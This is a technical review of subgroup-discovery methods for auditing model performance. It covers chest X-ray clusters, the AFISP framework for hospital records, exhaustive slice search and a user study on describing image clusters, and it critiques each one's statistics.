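Neither X-ray study applies this correction, but the 2026 results table gives enough information to do so. The confidence intervals imply that sampling variance makes up less than 3% of the variance in accuracy between the 15 discovered groups. For comparison, if the test images were split at random into 15 equal groups, each with a true accuracy of 0.87, the best and worst groups would typically differ by about 3 points. The best and worst discovered groups differ by 31 points. Both calculations assume that the images are independent. Some patients have several X-rays, but this could hardly explain a tenfold difference.

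The sizes of the groups make the comparison with metadata less fair. Frontal views are 18,894 of the 22,281 images, or 85%, so the model's accuracy on them can't be far from its overall accuracy. Even if its accuracy on all the other images was only 0.61, its accuracy on the frontal views would be about 0.92, just 5 points above the overall figure. A fairer baseline would combine recorded attributes, such as sex, age and view, into about 15 groups similar in size to the discovered ones.

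### Groups made of positive predictions

A5, the worst discovered group, has an accuracy of 0.61, a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. The model classifies about 98% of the group's members as positive, whether they are sick or healthy, so its accuracy on the group is almost the same as the prevalence, about 61%.

Bissoto and colleagues recognise that differences in prevalence can distort accuracy, and they cite the gaps in sensitivity, specificity and AUROC as evidence that prevalence isn't the whole explanation. These metrics are independent of prevalence but still depend on how the evaluator chose the group, which in this case involved using the model's predictions.

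The simplest possible sorting puts all the positive predictions in one group and all the negative ones in another. By definition, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0 in the first group, and these values are reversed in the second. This holds for any model that makes mistakes of both kinds, even if it works equally well for every kind of patient.

The published figures for the X-ray model imply a prevalence of about 15%. Images could be sorted into two groups by the model's prediction, without looking at them. With a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.94, the model's accuracy would be about 0.58 in the positive group and 0.91 in the negative group. Accuracy in the 15 discovered groups ranges from 0.61 to 0.92.

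AUROC has the same problem, because a group chosen for its high scores leaves out the healthy people with low scores, who are easiest to tell apart from the sick.

A hypothetical model shows the size of this effect. Its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for sick patients and one for healthy ones. Its overall AUROC is 0.86, and no subgroup is harder than any other. At the threshold where specificity is 0.94, its sensitivity is 0.49, close to the real model's 0.47. The AUROC falls to 0.69 among its positive predictions and to 0.79 among its negative ones.

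The table compares the two-way split with A5 and with A11, a discovered group in which about 96% of predictions are negative. The AUROCs for the split come from the hypothetical model, and the accuracies from the real model's published figures.

| | Positive predictions only | A5 | Negative predictions only | A11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.17 |
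| Specificity | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.97 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The only significant AUROC gap in the study is therefore about as large as sorting by prediction would produce on its own. Scores with a different distribution would give somewhat different numbers, but sorting would generally still lower the AUROC.

A5 does not contain every positive prediction, since the images also influenced the grouping. The positive predictions in A5 seem no less reliable than those elsewhere. About 61% of them are correct, against about 58% of all positive predictions. Because the published figures are rounded, the second number could be anywhere from 51% to 64%, but even 64% would be only 3 points higher. A standard report can convey the same information in one line by stating the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

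Repeating the search with BiomedCLIP embeddings but the same predictions supports the same conclusion. The worst group has an accuracy of 0.61, a sensitivity of 0.96, a specificity of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.67, all close to those of A5.

The weak skin group has the same explanation. The model's accuracy on this group was 5%, so it got about 701 of the 738 lesions wrong. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so at least 684 of the mistakes were benign lesions called malignant. When a disease is rare, most positive predictions are false alarms, even for a good model. If one lesion in 1,000 is malignant, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% will be right for fewer than 2% of the lesions it flags. A clinic might still accept 40 false alarms for each cancer found. The 5% accuracy therefore does not show that the model fails on a particular kind of lesion.

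### Groups with low sensitivity

Sorting by prediction also affects the other groups, because A5 contains a large share of the patients the model flags, which leaves fewer detected cases elsewhere. Eleven of the 15 groups have a sensitivity below the overall 0.47, which would be surprising if the groups reflected only differences between patients.

Sensitivity is 0.10 in group A0, which Bissoto and colleagues associate with men who have a high body mass index (BMI), and 0.17 in a BiomedCLIP group associated with older patients. The researchers suggest flagging patients with these characteristics for manual assessment. But in their own metadata table, sensitivity is close to the average for men (0.48), patients with a BMI above 40 (0.47) and patients over 60 (0.45).

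The paper does not give a figure for men with a high BMI, so that combination could still be a problem. More likely, the low sensitivity comes from the low scores that helped to define the groups, or from an unrecorded feature. Either way, a hospital that referred patients by age or weight would probably miss most of the failures.

### What survives, and which controls would help

Some of the results hold up. The planted marks show that the method can recover strong visual features. This finding does not depend on the size of a performance gap, because the researchers knew which images had which marks. The differences between groups are also clearly more than noise.

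A10 is the most convincing of the discovered groups, with an accuracy of 0.76, sensitivity of 0.77, specificity of 0.76 and AUROC of 0.87. Its scores are high for both sick and healthy patients, yet the model separates the two as well as it does overall. If the group had been formed only by selecting high scores, its AUROC would have been lower. The pattern is consistent with these patients sharing a feature that the model mistakes for a sign of disease, and the researchers noticed many pacemakers in the group. Clustering with BiomedCLIP produced a similar group, with an AUROC of 0.82. If the model does make this mistake, the threshold or the scores need adjusting for these patients.

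Groups A1 and A13 both consist of side views, but specificity is 0.97 in A1 and 0.91 in A13, and AUROC is 0.87 in A1 and 0.82 in A13. The confidence intervals for the AUROCs just overlap, so the possible difference between the groups needs testing on new data.

Three inexpensive controls would show how much the clustering adds:

- **Random groups of the same sizes.** These would measure how large a gap chance produces. The calculations above suggest only a few points.
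- **Groups formed from scores alone.** The evaluator would rank the test images by the model's score and cut the ranking into 15 groups with the same sizes as the discovered ones. If these have equally large gaps, the embeddings have not contributed to the size of the gap. The evaluator could also compare discovered groups only among patients with similar scores, as in the comparison of positive predictions for A5.
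- **Clustering with γ set to zero.** Any remaining gap could not come from feeding the predictions into the clustering. The 2025 paper plots the gap for values of γ well below 1, but it does not list the groups or their sensitivities at those values. The groups could still differ in prevalence, so the evaluator should not rely on accuracy alone.

None of these controls identifies the cause of a gap. To do that, researchers can change only the suspected feature. Mansouri (2026) did this in *Fisher-Glass Learning* with photographs of land birds and water birds. The rule for choosing a group selected water birds photographed against water, and Mansouri fixed this choice before the final test. Mansouri then pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% on new water backgrounds and 40.6% on land backgrounds.

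The birds and their labels were the same in both conditions, so the choice of group cannot explain the difference. The group had an accuracy of 92% on the original photographs, so a search for low accuracy would have missed it. A model can depend on a misleading feature and still do well wherever that feature is present. The equivalent test for A10 would be to edit pacemakers in or out of X-rays and see whether the scores change.

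### Using discovery to explain a known gap

Researchers can also use subgroup discovery to look for the cause of a performance gap between named groups. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used it to study models that detect pneumothorax less well in one sex than the other. Earlier researchers had found that this gap persisted when the training data contained equal numbers of men and women, and had ruled out breast shadows on the X-rays as the cause.

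Olesen and colleagues clustered X-rays by the model's internal features so that the clusters would depend only on information the model could use. They analyzed patients with and without the disease separately and ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The best and worst clusters differed in how common chest drains were. Together with earlier work, this suggested that the model treats a drain as a sign of disease.

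The researchers drew that hypothesis from the clusters and then tested it directly. The model consistently gave higher scores to patients with a drain, regardless of their sex or whether they had a pneumothorax. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, so a model that relies on drains will raise more false alarms among the men.

Olesen and colleagues compared the AUROCs for men and women on two versions of the CheXpert test set. The difference between the sexes was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not after they made drains equally common in men and women (p > 0.1). The drains probably explain much of the gap, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap is zero, and the clusters also differed in other diseases.

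The same method found a possible new cause of errors in detecting atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. The researchers noticed ECG wires in some clusters and labelled 100 images from the best cluster and 100 from the worst. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the labelled images from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% from the worst and 99% from the best. The model seems to use the wires as a sign of atelectasis, although the people who labelled the images were not radiologists.

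The Brier score does not solve the problem of sorting by prediction. Even a model whose probabilities are exactly right has an expected Brier score of 0.24 for patients it gives a probability of 0.6, and 0.09 for those it gives 0.1, so a cluster of uncertain cases will look worse than a cluster of clear ones. This matters less for Olesen and colleagues than for Bissoto and colleagues, because Olesen and colleagues base their conclusion on the comparison in which drains were balanced between the sexes, which does not use the clusters.

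## Hospital records: subgroups found from the worst-performing patients

Subbaswamy and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built AFISP (Algorithmic Framework for Identifying Subgroups with Performance disparities) for hospital records. It finds the part of a dataset where a model performs worst, then identifies which patients are in it and describes them in words as groups. For a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, AFISP returned 13 groups. The largest performance gaps are too big to be chance, but part of them probably reflects how ill the patients were rather than a fault in the model.

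### From the worst patients to a written rule

AFISP has six stages:

1. The evaluator chooses the features that may define a group. The model need not use them as inputs.
2. For a given fraction α (alpha) of the data, the algorithm finds the patients with the highest expected loss given those features. Loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is.
3. The evaluator repeats this for many values of α and plots the model's performance against α. This plot is the performance stability curve. The evaluator then takes the largest α at which performance falls below an acceptable minimum.
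4. A second algorithm, SIRUS, learns short if-then rules that separate the patients in that subset from everyone else.
5. AFISP keeps a rule only if the model does significantly worse than the minimum on the patients it describes, and if their loss is high enough compared with everyone else's.
6. The evaluator tests whether the gap can be fixed, for example by retraining the model with more patients from the group.

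Stage 2 solves this problem:

maximise E[ loss(M(X), Y) | W ∈ S ] over all S with P(W ∈ S) = α

Here M is the model, X its inputs, Y the true outcome and W the chosen features. S is a set of feature values, such as "anaemia and lung disease". The algorithm searches all groups that contain a fraction α of the patients and are defined by W alone, and selects the one with the highest average loss.

An invented hospital with two features shows how this works.

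| Patients | Share of all patients | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and lung disease | 5% | 0.60 |
| Lung disease only | 10% | 0.15 |
| Anaemia only | 15% | 0.10 |
| Neither | 70% | 0.05 |

The worst 5% are the patients with both anaemia and lung disease. The worst 15% also include those with lung disease only, which lowers the average loss to 0.30. The average loss is 0.20 for the worst 30% and 0.095 for all patients. The average losses for these four groups, plotted against α, form a stability curve. A rule-learner given the worst 5% would return "anaemia and lung disease".

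In stage 2, AFISP selects patients by their predicted loss, using an algorithm from *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020). The algorithm splits the data into several parts. For each part, it learns from the other parts how loss depends on the features, predicts the loss of the patients left out, and selects those whose predicted loss is above a cut-off. A patient's own outcome therefore does not affect whether that patient is selected. Someone whose risk the model predicted well can still be in the worst subset if the model does badly on similar patients.

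For stage 4, AFISP uses *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019), a method designed to give similar rules when the data change slightly. SIRUS grows a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Every path down a tree is a rule, and SIRUS keeps the rules that recur across many trees. On records of 887 Titanic passengers, it produced seven rules, including one that gives men a survival rate of 19% and women 74%. When the researchers varied the data, five or six of the seven rules typically stayed the same.

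In AFISP, SIRUS predicts whether a patient belongs to the worst subset, instead of predicting survival. It did this fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.895. At a threshold that caught 80% of the worst subset, its specificity was 0.863. Because the worst subset was only a tenth of the patients, fewer than four in ten of the patients selected at that threshold belonged to it, so the rules describe the subset only approximately.

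### Thirteen groups at five hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried AFISP on a model inspired by the Advanced Alert Monitor, a warning system that reduced deaths when 19 hospitals adopted it. They built this model for the study, so the results do not apply to the deployed system. The model predicts whether a patient outside intensive care will die in hospital, be transferred to intensive care unexpectedly or need a long stay there. They trained it on data from one Johns Hopkins hospital and tested it on 60,998 admissions to five, to simulate deployment at new sites.

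The researchers chose 91 features. More than 80 were other illnesses, and the rest included age, sex, hospital size, and how and when the patient arrived. Race was not among them, so a racial gap could have shown up only through a feature correlated with race.

The model's AUROC was 0.986 on all patients and 0.919 on the worst 5%. The researchers trained a baseline model to stand in for an existing system and took its AUROC on the same dataset, 0.944, as the acceptable minimum. The model's AUROC fell below this minimum at an α of about 10%, and the researchers then used SIRUS to describe the worst 10% of patients.

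| Group | AUROC (95% interval) | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 562 |
| 2. Nonspecific lung disease and low blood oxygen | 0.82 (0.77–0.86) | 310 |
| 3. Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) | 306 |
| 4. Sepsis and anaemia | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) | 606 |
| 5. Acute respiratory failure, no bronchitis | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 1,095 |
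| 6. Nonspecific lung disease and low blood oxygen | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 1,468 |
| 7. Acute respiratory failure | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) | 1,137 |
| 8. Sepsis | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) | 1,361 |
| 9. Low blood oxygen | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) | 1,587 |
| 10. Nonspecific lung disease, not admitted from emergency | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 468 |
| 11. Nonspecific lung disease, no infection | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) | 422 |
| 12. From a nursing facility, admitted from emergency | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) | 2,196 |
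| 13. From a nursing facility | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) | 3,035 |

Groups 2 and 6 have the same description but different sizes, so at least one of the published descriptions must be wrong.

Nine of the 13 descriptions combine two features, so a report that covers one feature at a time would not list them. The paper's conclusion that such a report would miss all nine is a little too strong, because six of them, judging by their descriptions, lie entirely inside a one-feature group that is also among the 13. For example, everyone in group 3 has sepsis, which a one-feature report would have flagged with an AUROC of 0.91, though it would not have shown that the AUROC drops to 0.83 for patients who also have acute respiratory failure.

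The remaining three groups (1, 10 and 11), which include the worst-performing group, all combine nonspecific lung disease with something else. Neither lung disease nor anaemia is on the list by itself, so a one-feature report would be most likely to miss these patients.

### Reading the stability curve

Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that the curve can reveal a problem even when SIRUS cannot describe the affected patients with a short rule. They interpret a nearly flat curve as a sign that the model does not perform badly on any detectable group defined by the chosen features.

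*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of clinical risk models, gives three possible explanations for a clean result: there is no disparity, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test. The result looks the same in each case. Small groups are a particular problem for the stability curve because the variance of the estimated loss contains a factor of 1/α², where α is the fraction of patients in the group, so halving α can double the standard error. The learning step can also smooth over rare patients with high losses, which makes the worst case look better than it is.

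Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria checked an earlier version of the curve against a real change of hospital. They asked how accurate their sepsis-diagnosis model would be if doctors ordered a laboratory test more often while the mix of patients stayed the same. At the first hospital, 11% of patients had the test, compared with 23% at the second. In the first hospital's data, the rate reached 23% in the worst-performing 39% of patients. The model's estimated accuracy on that subset roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one model and two hospitals in the same network.

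### Chance and reuse of the data

The methods section describes no holdout set for the 13 rules. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the worst subset, learned the rules and measured each group's AUROC on the same 60,998 admissions. Splitting the data in stage 2 keeps a patient's own data from affecting whether that patient is selected, but it does not test the finished rules on new patients. The groups' AUROCs are therefore probably somewhat too low.

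Selecting groups for their low scores cannot matter much to the results for the worst groups. The interval for group 1 implies a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the later comparison with exhaustive search involved 34,716 possible groups. If that many groups of similar size all had the same true AUROC, the lowest estimate would typically be about 6 points too low by chance. Group 1 is 13 points below the minimum and almost 18 below the overall figure.

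The evidence is weaker for the groups at the bottom of the table. The paper reports that all 13 groups had AUROCs significantly below 0.944, with p-values under 0.0001 after correction for multiple tests. But the 95% interval for group 11 extends to 0.95, so it includes 0.944, and the p-value should be about 0.03 before any correction. The researchers tested whether 100 bootstrap AUROCs, each computed on a random resample of the group, were below 0.944. They may have treated these as 100 independent measurements, which would make the standard error ten times too small. Groups 1 to 9 would probably still be significantly below 0.944 under a stricter test, because their intervals end at 0.93 or lower. Confirming the result for groups 10 to 13 would require new data.

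### Worse predictions or sicker patients

AFISP does not use the model's predictions to form groups, so it avoids the main problem with the X-ray clusters. A weaker version of the problem remains because expected loss, like the Brier score, is higher for uncertain cases even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Expected log loss, a standard measure, is then 11 times as high for a patient with a 30% risk of deteriorating as for one with a 1% risk. A search for high loss will therefore favour groups in which deterioration is common. Sepsis, respiratory failure and low blood oxygen fit that pattern.

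The AUROCs are also hard to compare. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, point out that an AUROC calculated within a group compares that group's members only with each other. The overall AUROC also includes easy comparisons between very ill patients and fairly healthy ones.

These easy comparisons can account for a large gap. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 patients, 5,000 are very ill. Of these, 1,500 deteriorate, compared with only 95 of the other 95,000. The model scores every very ill patient higher than all the others, and its AUROC is 0.81 within each group but 0.98 overall. An evaluator who compared 0.81 with 0.98 would conclude that the model fails on the very ill, although it ranks them as well as it ranks the others.

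Wang and colleagues propose a group-level AUROC that counts every pair with at least one member in the group. In this example, it is 0.99 for the very ill patients. A hospital that uses one alarm threshold for all patients needs this figure, but the ordinary AUROC also matters when a nurse must decide which of two very ill patients to see first.

The 0.944 minimum has the same weakness, because it is the baseline model's AUROC on all patients. A fairer test would run the baseline on each of the 13 groups. If the baseline also scored about 0.81 on group 1, those patients are probably hard to rank. In 2020, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria made this kind of comparison with qSOFA, a simple score that doctors use to spot deterioration. They ran it on the same worst-case patients as their sepsis model, and the model did better at every fraction.

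*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities.

### Collecting more data from a weak group

Retraining gives some evidence that having sicker patients is not the only reason for the gap in group 1. Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of patients from that group, left the rest of the training data unchanged, and averaged the results of ten random samples for each number. Adding patients raised the AUROC for both the group and the whole dataset. With 2,000 training patients from group 1, the group's AUROC would be similar to that of many other groups in the table. More data would not have helped if it were impossible to rank these patients any better.

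The researchers describe the gap as largely fixable. But every group in the table is below 0.944, so a group that matched the others would still be flagged.

Some of the improvement may also have come from the model learning how the hospitals differ. The original model was trained on patients from one hospital, the added patients came from the other four, and the test covered all five. Adding the same number of patients from those four hospitals, but from outside group 1, would separate this effect from the effect of adding group 1 patients.

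Collecting the data could take years. Group 1 makes up 0.9% of admissions, so a hospital network would need about 217,000 admissions to find 2,000 such patients. That is about 70% of the eligible admissions to the five hospitals from 2016 to 2021.

*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found no considerable trade-off between overall and subgroup accuracy in two collections of intensive-care records when researchers added data from whole new sources. This finding is relevant to developers who might worry that focusing on one group would harm the rest.

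More data will not fix every gap. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) warns that even in a diverse dataset, bias can also come from the choice of outcome or from a group's greater complexity. For example, the care-allocation algorithm predicted cost instead of need, so adding patients would not have corrected its bias. Sometimes the model is too simple, and for these cases Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest trying a more flexible one or adding features.

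### Comparison with an exhaustive search

A more obvious approach is to check every combination of features. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which does this one level at a time, starting with groups that share one feature value, then adding a second, and so on. It flags a group if the model's average loss is significantly higher for that group than for everyone else and the difference is large relative to the spread of individual losses. When a model used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, the first group Slice Finder listed was married people, who made up 14,065 of about 30,000 records.

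Subbaswamy and colleagues ran Slice Finder on their hospital data with at most two features per group. It searched 34,716 candidates and flagged 748. They report that these included all 13 of AFISP's groups, which is hard to reconcile with their minimum group size of 400 patients, because groups 2 and 3 have only 310 and 306.

They also compared the two methods on simulated data, where they knew which group the methods should find. Each dataset had 10,000 cases and ten yes-or-no features. The researchers chose a group defined by two features and replaced about half of its labels with wrong ones, so that the model could do no better than guess in that group. They repeated this 50 times. They reported that Slice Finder found the group 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4% (p = 0.073), but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of trials out of 50. The percentages match the midpoints of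 the confidence intervals for 49 and 43 successes, which would make the real rates 98% and 86%. With those counts, the p-value is 0.03 or 0.06, depending on the test.

The simulated group was also easy to find because it contained a quarter of all cases, whereas the groups in the hospital data contained between 0.5% and 5% of patients. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how many rare groups AFISP misses.

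AFISP's advantage is speed. With 25 yes-or-no features there are 1,200 possible groups defined by two features, and with 5,000 there are about 50 million. In timing tests over that range on a 64-core server, Slice Finder slowed down far more than AFISP. Allowing a third feature also greatly increases the number of possible groups. Even if all 91 hospital features were yes-or-no, there would be almost a million three-feature groups. But the hospital results don't show that AFISP's speed is needed, because SIRUS could use up to three features and none of the 13 groups has more than two.

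Chung and colleagues suggest searching a sample to save time. On the census data, a sample of 1 in 128 recovered most of the groups found in the full data. This works for a group as large as married people, but a sample of 1 in 128 from the hospital data would contain only about four patients from group 1.

Better algorithms have since made exhaustive search more practical. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for groups with a low AUROC. Before examining a group's subgroups, it calculates the lowest AUROC that any of them could have, and skips them all if that is not low enough to make the list of results. On one census dataset with 41 features, this cut the time needed to search groups defined by up to four features from about 20 hours to 12 minutes.

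That 101-fold gain came with a setting that does not account for group size. When Siegl and colleagues gave full weight to size and to a balance of positive and negative cases, the gain on the same data was 6.4-fold. The weighting matters because a plain search for the lowest AUROC tends to find tiny groups. In tests on five datasets, the top five groups from the plain search averaged between 22 and 29 members, and only 1 of the 25 groups passed a significance test on separate data. With the weighting and other safeguards, 99 of the top 100 groups passed on the largest dataset, but none passed on the smallest, which had 690 records.

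### A complete list or a readable one

At ten minutes per group, an expert would need about 125 hours to review 748 groups and about two hours to review 13. Subbaswamy and colleagues accept that a safety evaluator would want to find every weak group, but they argue that most of the 748 overlap heavily and that AFISP's short list is more useful for suggesting what to investigate.

To support this, they placed all the groups on a two-dimensional map that reflects shared patients and the model's losses. Most of the 748 groups pointed in a similar direction to at least one of the 13, and the exceptions had relatively high AUROCs (about 0.9 or more). The map is only indirect evidence, though, because two groups can point in the same direction when the model has similar losses on both, even if they share few patients. The share of patients in the 748 groups who also belong to one of the 13 would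 be a clearer measure.

AFISP's own list is also repetitive. Eight of the 13 groups involve nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure. Group 5 contains 1,095 of the 1,137 patients with acute respiratory failure and has the same AUROC as all 1,137, so it adds almost no information.

Chung and colleagues' Slice Finder avoids this kind of repetition by not subdividing a group it has already flagged, but it would therefore stop at sepsis and never report the much lower AUROC for sepsis with respiratory failure. Siegl and colleagues handle this better by scoring a narrow group by how much worse it is than the broader groups that contain it. Leaving aside their weighting for size and balance, group 5 would score about zero, and group 3 would score 0.06 because its AUROC is 0.83 and the lowest among the broader groups is 0.89. An evaluator could run a complete search and then use this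 rule to shorten the list, so completeness and readability need not conflict as much as the comparison between 748 and 13 suggests.

### What recorded features make possible

A written rule is easier to interpret and reuse than an image cluster. Of the 15 X-ray groups that Bissoto and colleagues found with ordinary CLIP, seven have "unknown" as all or part of their description. Two of these, A4 and A14, have the same description, "support devices, unknown", but sensitivities of 0.39 and 0.15. With a rule from AFISP, another hospital can find its own patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease and check the model on them without embedding or clustering software.

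The other hospital does need to record the same features in the same way, and early enough to use them. Hospitals often finalise diagnosis codes after a patient goes home. A rule based on codes finalised that late can be used to evaluate a model, but not to warn a doctor on the day of admission. Some diagnoses, such as acute respiratory failure, may also be part of the deterioration the model is meant to predict.

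AFISP also cannot find a group that differs only in something nobody recorded. If the chest X-ray data had no field for chest drains, this kind of search could find the problem only through other features that correlate with drains. AFISP is useful for finding combinations of recorded features that nobody thought to check.

AFISP also cannot find patients who are missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that does very badly on people with HIV. If the evaluation data contain few or no such patients, AFISP will not detect the failure. All five hospitals belonged to one network, so the researchers could not check whether the model would also perform poorly on the 13 groups elsewhere.

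The researchers also tested only one prediction per admission, made from the patient's first data, whereas a real warning system updates its predictions throughout the stay. AUROC does not show how many events such a system would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. They recommend repeating the analysis with measures that show these errors, which could identify different groups.

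## Photographs: whether people can say what a discovered subgroup is

Unlike AFISP's rules, a cluster of images needs someone to describe it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people correctly describe clusters of everyday photographs. About three-quarters of the descriptions were correct with one discovery method and about half with another. Newer methods name the groups automatically, but those names also need checking, because a model can fail on the images in a group and still do well on most other images that fit the name.

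### Fifteen people and sixty groups

The researchers trained a network on COCO, a large collection of photographs of ordinary scenes. They chose five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and looked for groups of photographs in which the network missed the object. Three methods each supplied four groups per object, which made 60 in all:

- The original Domino clusters photographs by embedding, true label and prediction.
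- PlaneSpot clusters them by the network's own internal features and its confidence, and favours large groups with many errors.
- The baseline drew photographs at random from the network's mistakes, as a developer without a discovery tool might.

Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. Each group was shown as 20 photographs with the misses outlined in red. The student wrote a description of where the model does badly, marked the photographs that fitted it, and rated how hard the description was to write. The study collected 180 descriptions, three for each group.

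Johnson and colleagues then tested the descriptions on new samples of photographs. CLIP, the network that supplies Domino's embeddings, ranked the photographs of each object by their similarity to the description. The researchers looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really fitted. They counted a description as correct if

accuracy on typical photographs of the object − accuracy on photographs that fit the description > 20 points

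The typical photographs were the 100 that CLIP placed closest to the phrase "a photo of [object]". Accuracy here is the share of objects that the network found.

The researchers kept only the 136 of 180 descriptions for which they found at least 15 fitting photographs. The results therefore provide little evidence about descriptions of rare things, which a safety evaluator may care about most.

Of the 136 descriptions, 51% were correct. This share changed a good deal when the researchers repeated the check in two other ways.

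| How the researchers checked | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Comparison with all photographs of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Same comparison, different search for fitting photographs | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The methods rank in the same order in every row. In the main check, only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and it stayed significant at every threshold the researchers tried from 10 to 40 points. PlaneSpot beat the baseline significantly only at 30 points.

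The test treated all the descriptions as independent, although three students described each group. In the worst case, where the three descriptions of a group are always right or wrong together, the standard error would be about 1.7 times as large. Domino's lead of 38 points would still be more than twice this larger standard error. Domino may also have had a small advantage because CLIP was used both to form its groups and to search for the test photographs.

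The absolute percentages are much less certain. For broccoli, the network found 88% of the objects in the typical photographs but only 58% in all photographs, probably because CLIP tends to select clear, unobstructed views. In a small trial with five descriptions, changing only the search method lowered the network's accuracy on photographs that fit the descriptions from 47% to 30%, a 17-point difference that is nearly as large as the 20-point threshold.

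### Coherent groups and wrong descriptions

Both discovery methods made the groups easier to describe. On average, about 13 of the 20 photographs fitted the student's description, compared with about 9 in the baseline. Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between the number of fitting photographs and whether the description was correct (a rank correlation of 0.06), although researchers had often treated such coherence as evidence that a group is useful. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two discovery methods. With fewer than 90 descriptions, the study could have missed a weak link, but a strong one is unlikely.

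The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different ones for 30%. Everyone recognised "broccoli on pizza", for example. The definition of agreement was generous in that only one of two annotators had to judge a pair of descriptions equivalent. But it was also strict, because it would separate "children eating broccoli" from "broccoli and small children", although a developer might respond to both in the same way.

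Johnson and colleagues suggest a reason why a coherent group can mislead. Suppose a network finds 70% of stop signs, whether or not there is snow, and the data include 200 photographs of stop signs in snow. The network misses 60 of these. A method that looks for similar photographs with many errors could group most of those 60 together and leave the 140 successes in other groups. A viewer would see 20 snowy photographs, nearly all of them misses, and write "stop signs in snow". The description would fit every photograph but wrongly suggest that the network does worse in snow. The company might then pay to collect more snowy photographs unnecessarily.

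The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the X-ray group described as "high BMI, males". Sensitivity was very low in that group, but not among men or very obese patients in general.

The participants were students looking at familiar objects. Radiologists might describe a group of X-rays better because they know the field, or worse because the differences are subtler. Several students asked to see more than the 20 photographs, and one wanted to search for other examples to test a description. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools for finding more examples, especially counterexamples.

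### Metadata profiles

Bissoto and colleagues calculated what set each of their X-ray groups apart instead of relying on a viewer's guess. They compared every recorded attribute inside the group with the same attribute in all the other images, then listed the distinguishing attributes in a metadata profile.

For categories, such as sex or the direction of the X-ray, they used Cohen's h, which has this standard formula:

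h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ is the attribute's share inside the group and p₂ its share outside. Of the 22,281 test images, 2,960 are back-to-front views. Suppose a group of 1,000 images contains 300 of them. Then p₁ is 30%, and p₂ is 2,660 out of 21,281, or 12.5%. The two terms are 1.159 and 0.723, so h is 0.44.

For numbers such as age, the researchers used Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation. If ages have a standard deviation of 17 years, a d of 0.3 is a difference of about five years.

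An attribute entered the profile only if it passed two tests. It had to be statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the expected share of reported findings that are false below 5%. Its h or d also had to be at least 0.3 in either direction. In a dataset this large, the second test excludes more attributes than the first, since even an h of 0.1 would give an uncorrected p-value of about 0.002 for a group of 1,000.

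The 0.3 threshold keeps the profiles short, but it can leave out a small population that is markedly overrepresented in a group. About 5% of the test images come from Black patients. If a hypothetical group of 1,000 images included 130 from Black patients, their share would be 13%, against 4.9% elsewhere. That gives an h of 0.29, just below the threshold, so the profile would not mention race. Black patients could therefore be substantially overrepresented in some groups even though no published profile mentions them.

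View and projection were most strongly associated with the groups, and support devices were also associated with them. Sex was mildly associated with five of the 15 groups. Of 12 other diseases recorded in the data, only three had any significant association with the groups, and oedema (fluid in the lungs) had the most. The profiles also include the model's scores, which were the defining feature of A5 and one of the defining features of A10.

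The profiles do not show why accuracy is 6 points lower in A13 than in A1, although both are groups of side views, or why sensitivity is 24 points lower in A14 than in A4. Judging by its confidence interval, A4's sensitivity was estimated from only about 25 patients with the disease, so the true gap between A4 and A14 could be much smaller. A6, where sensitivity is 0.22, has no strong association with any recorded attribute.

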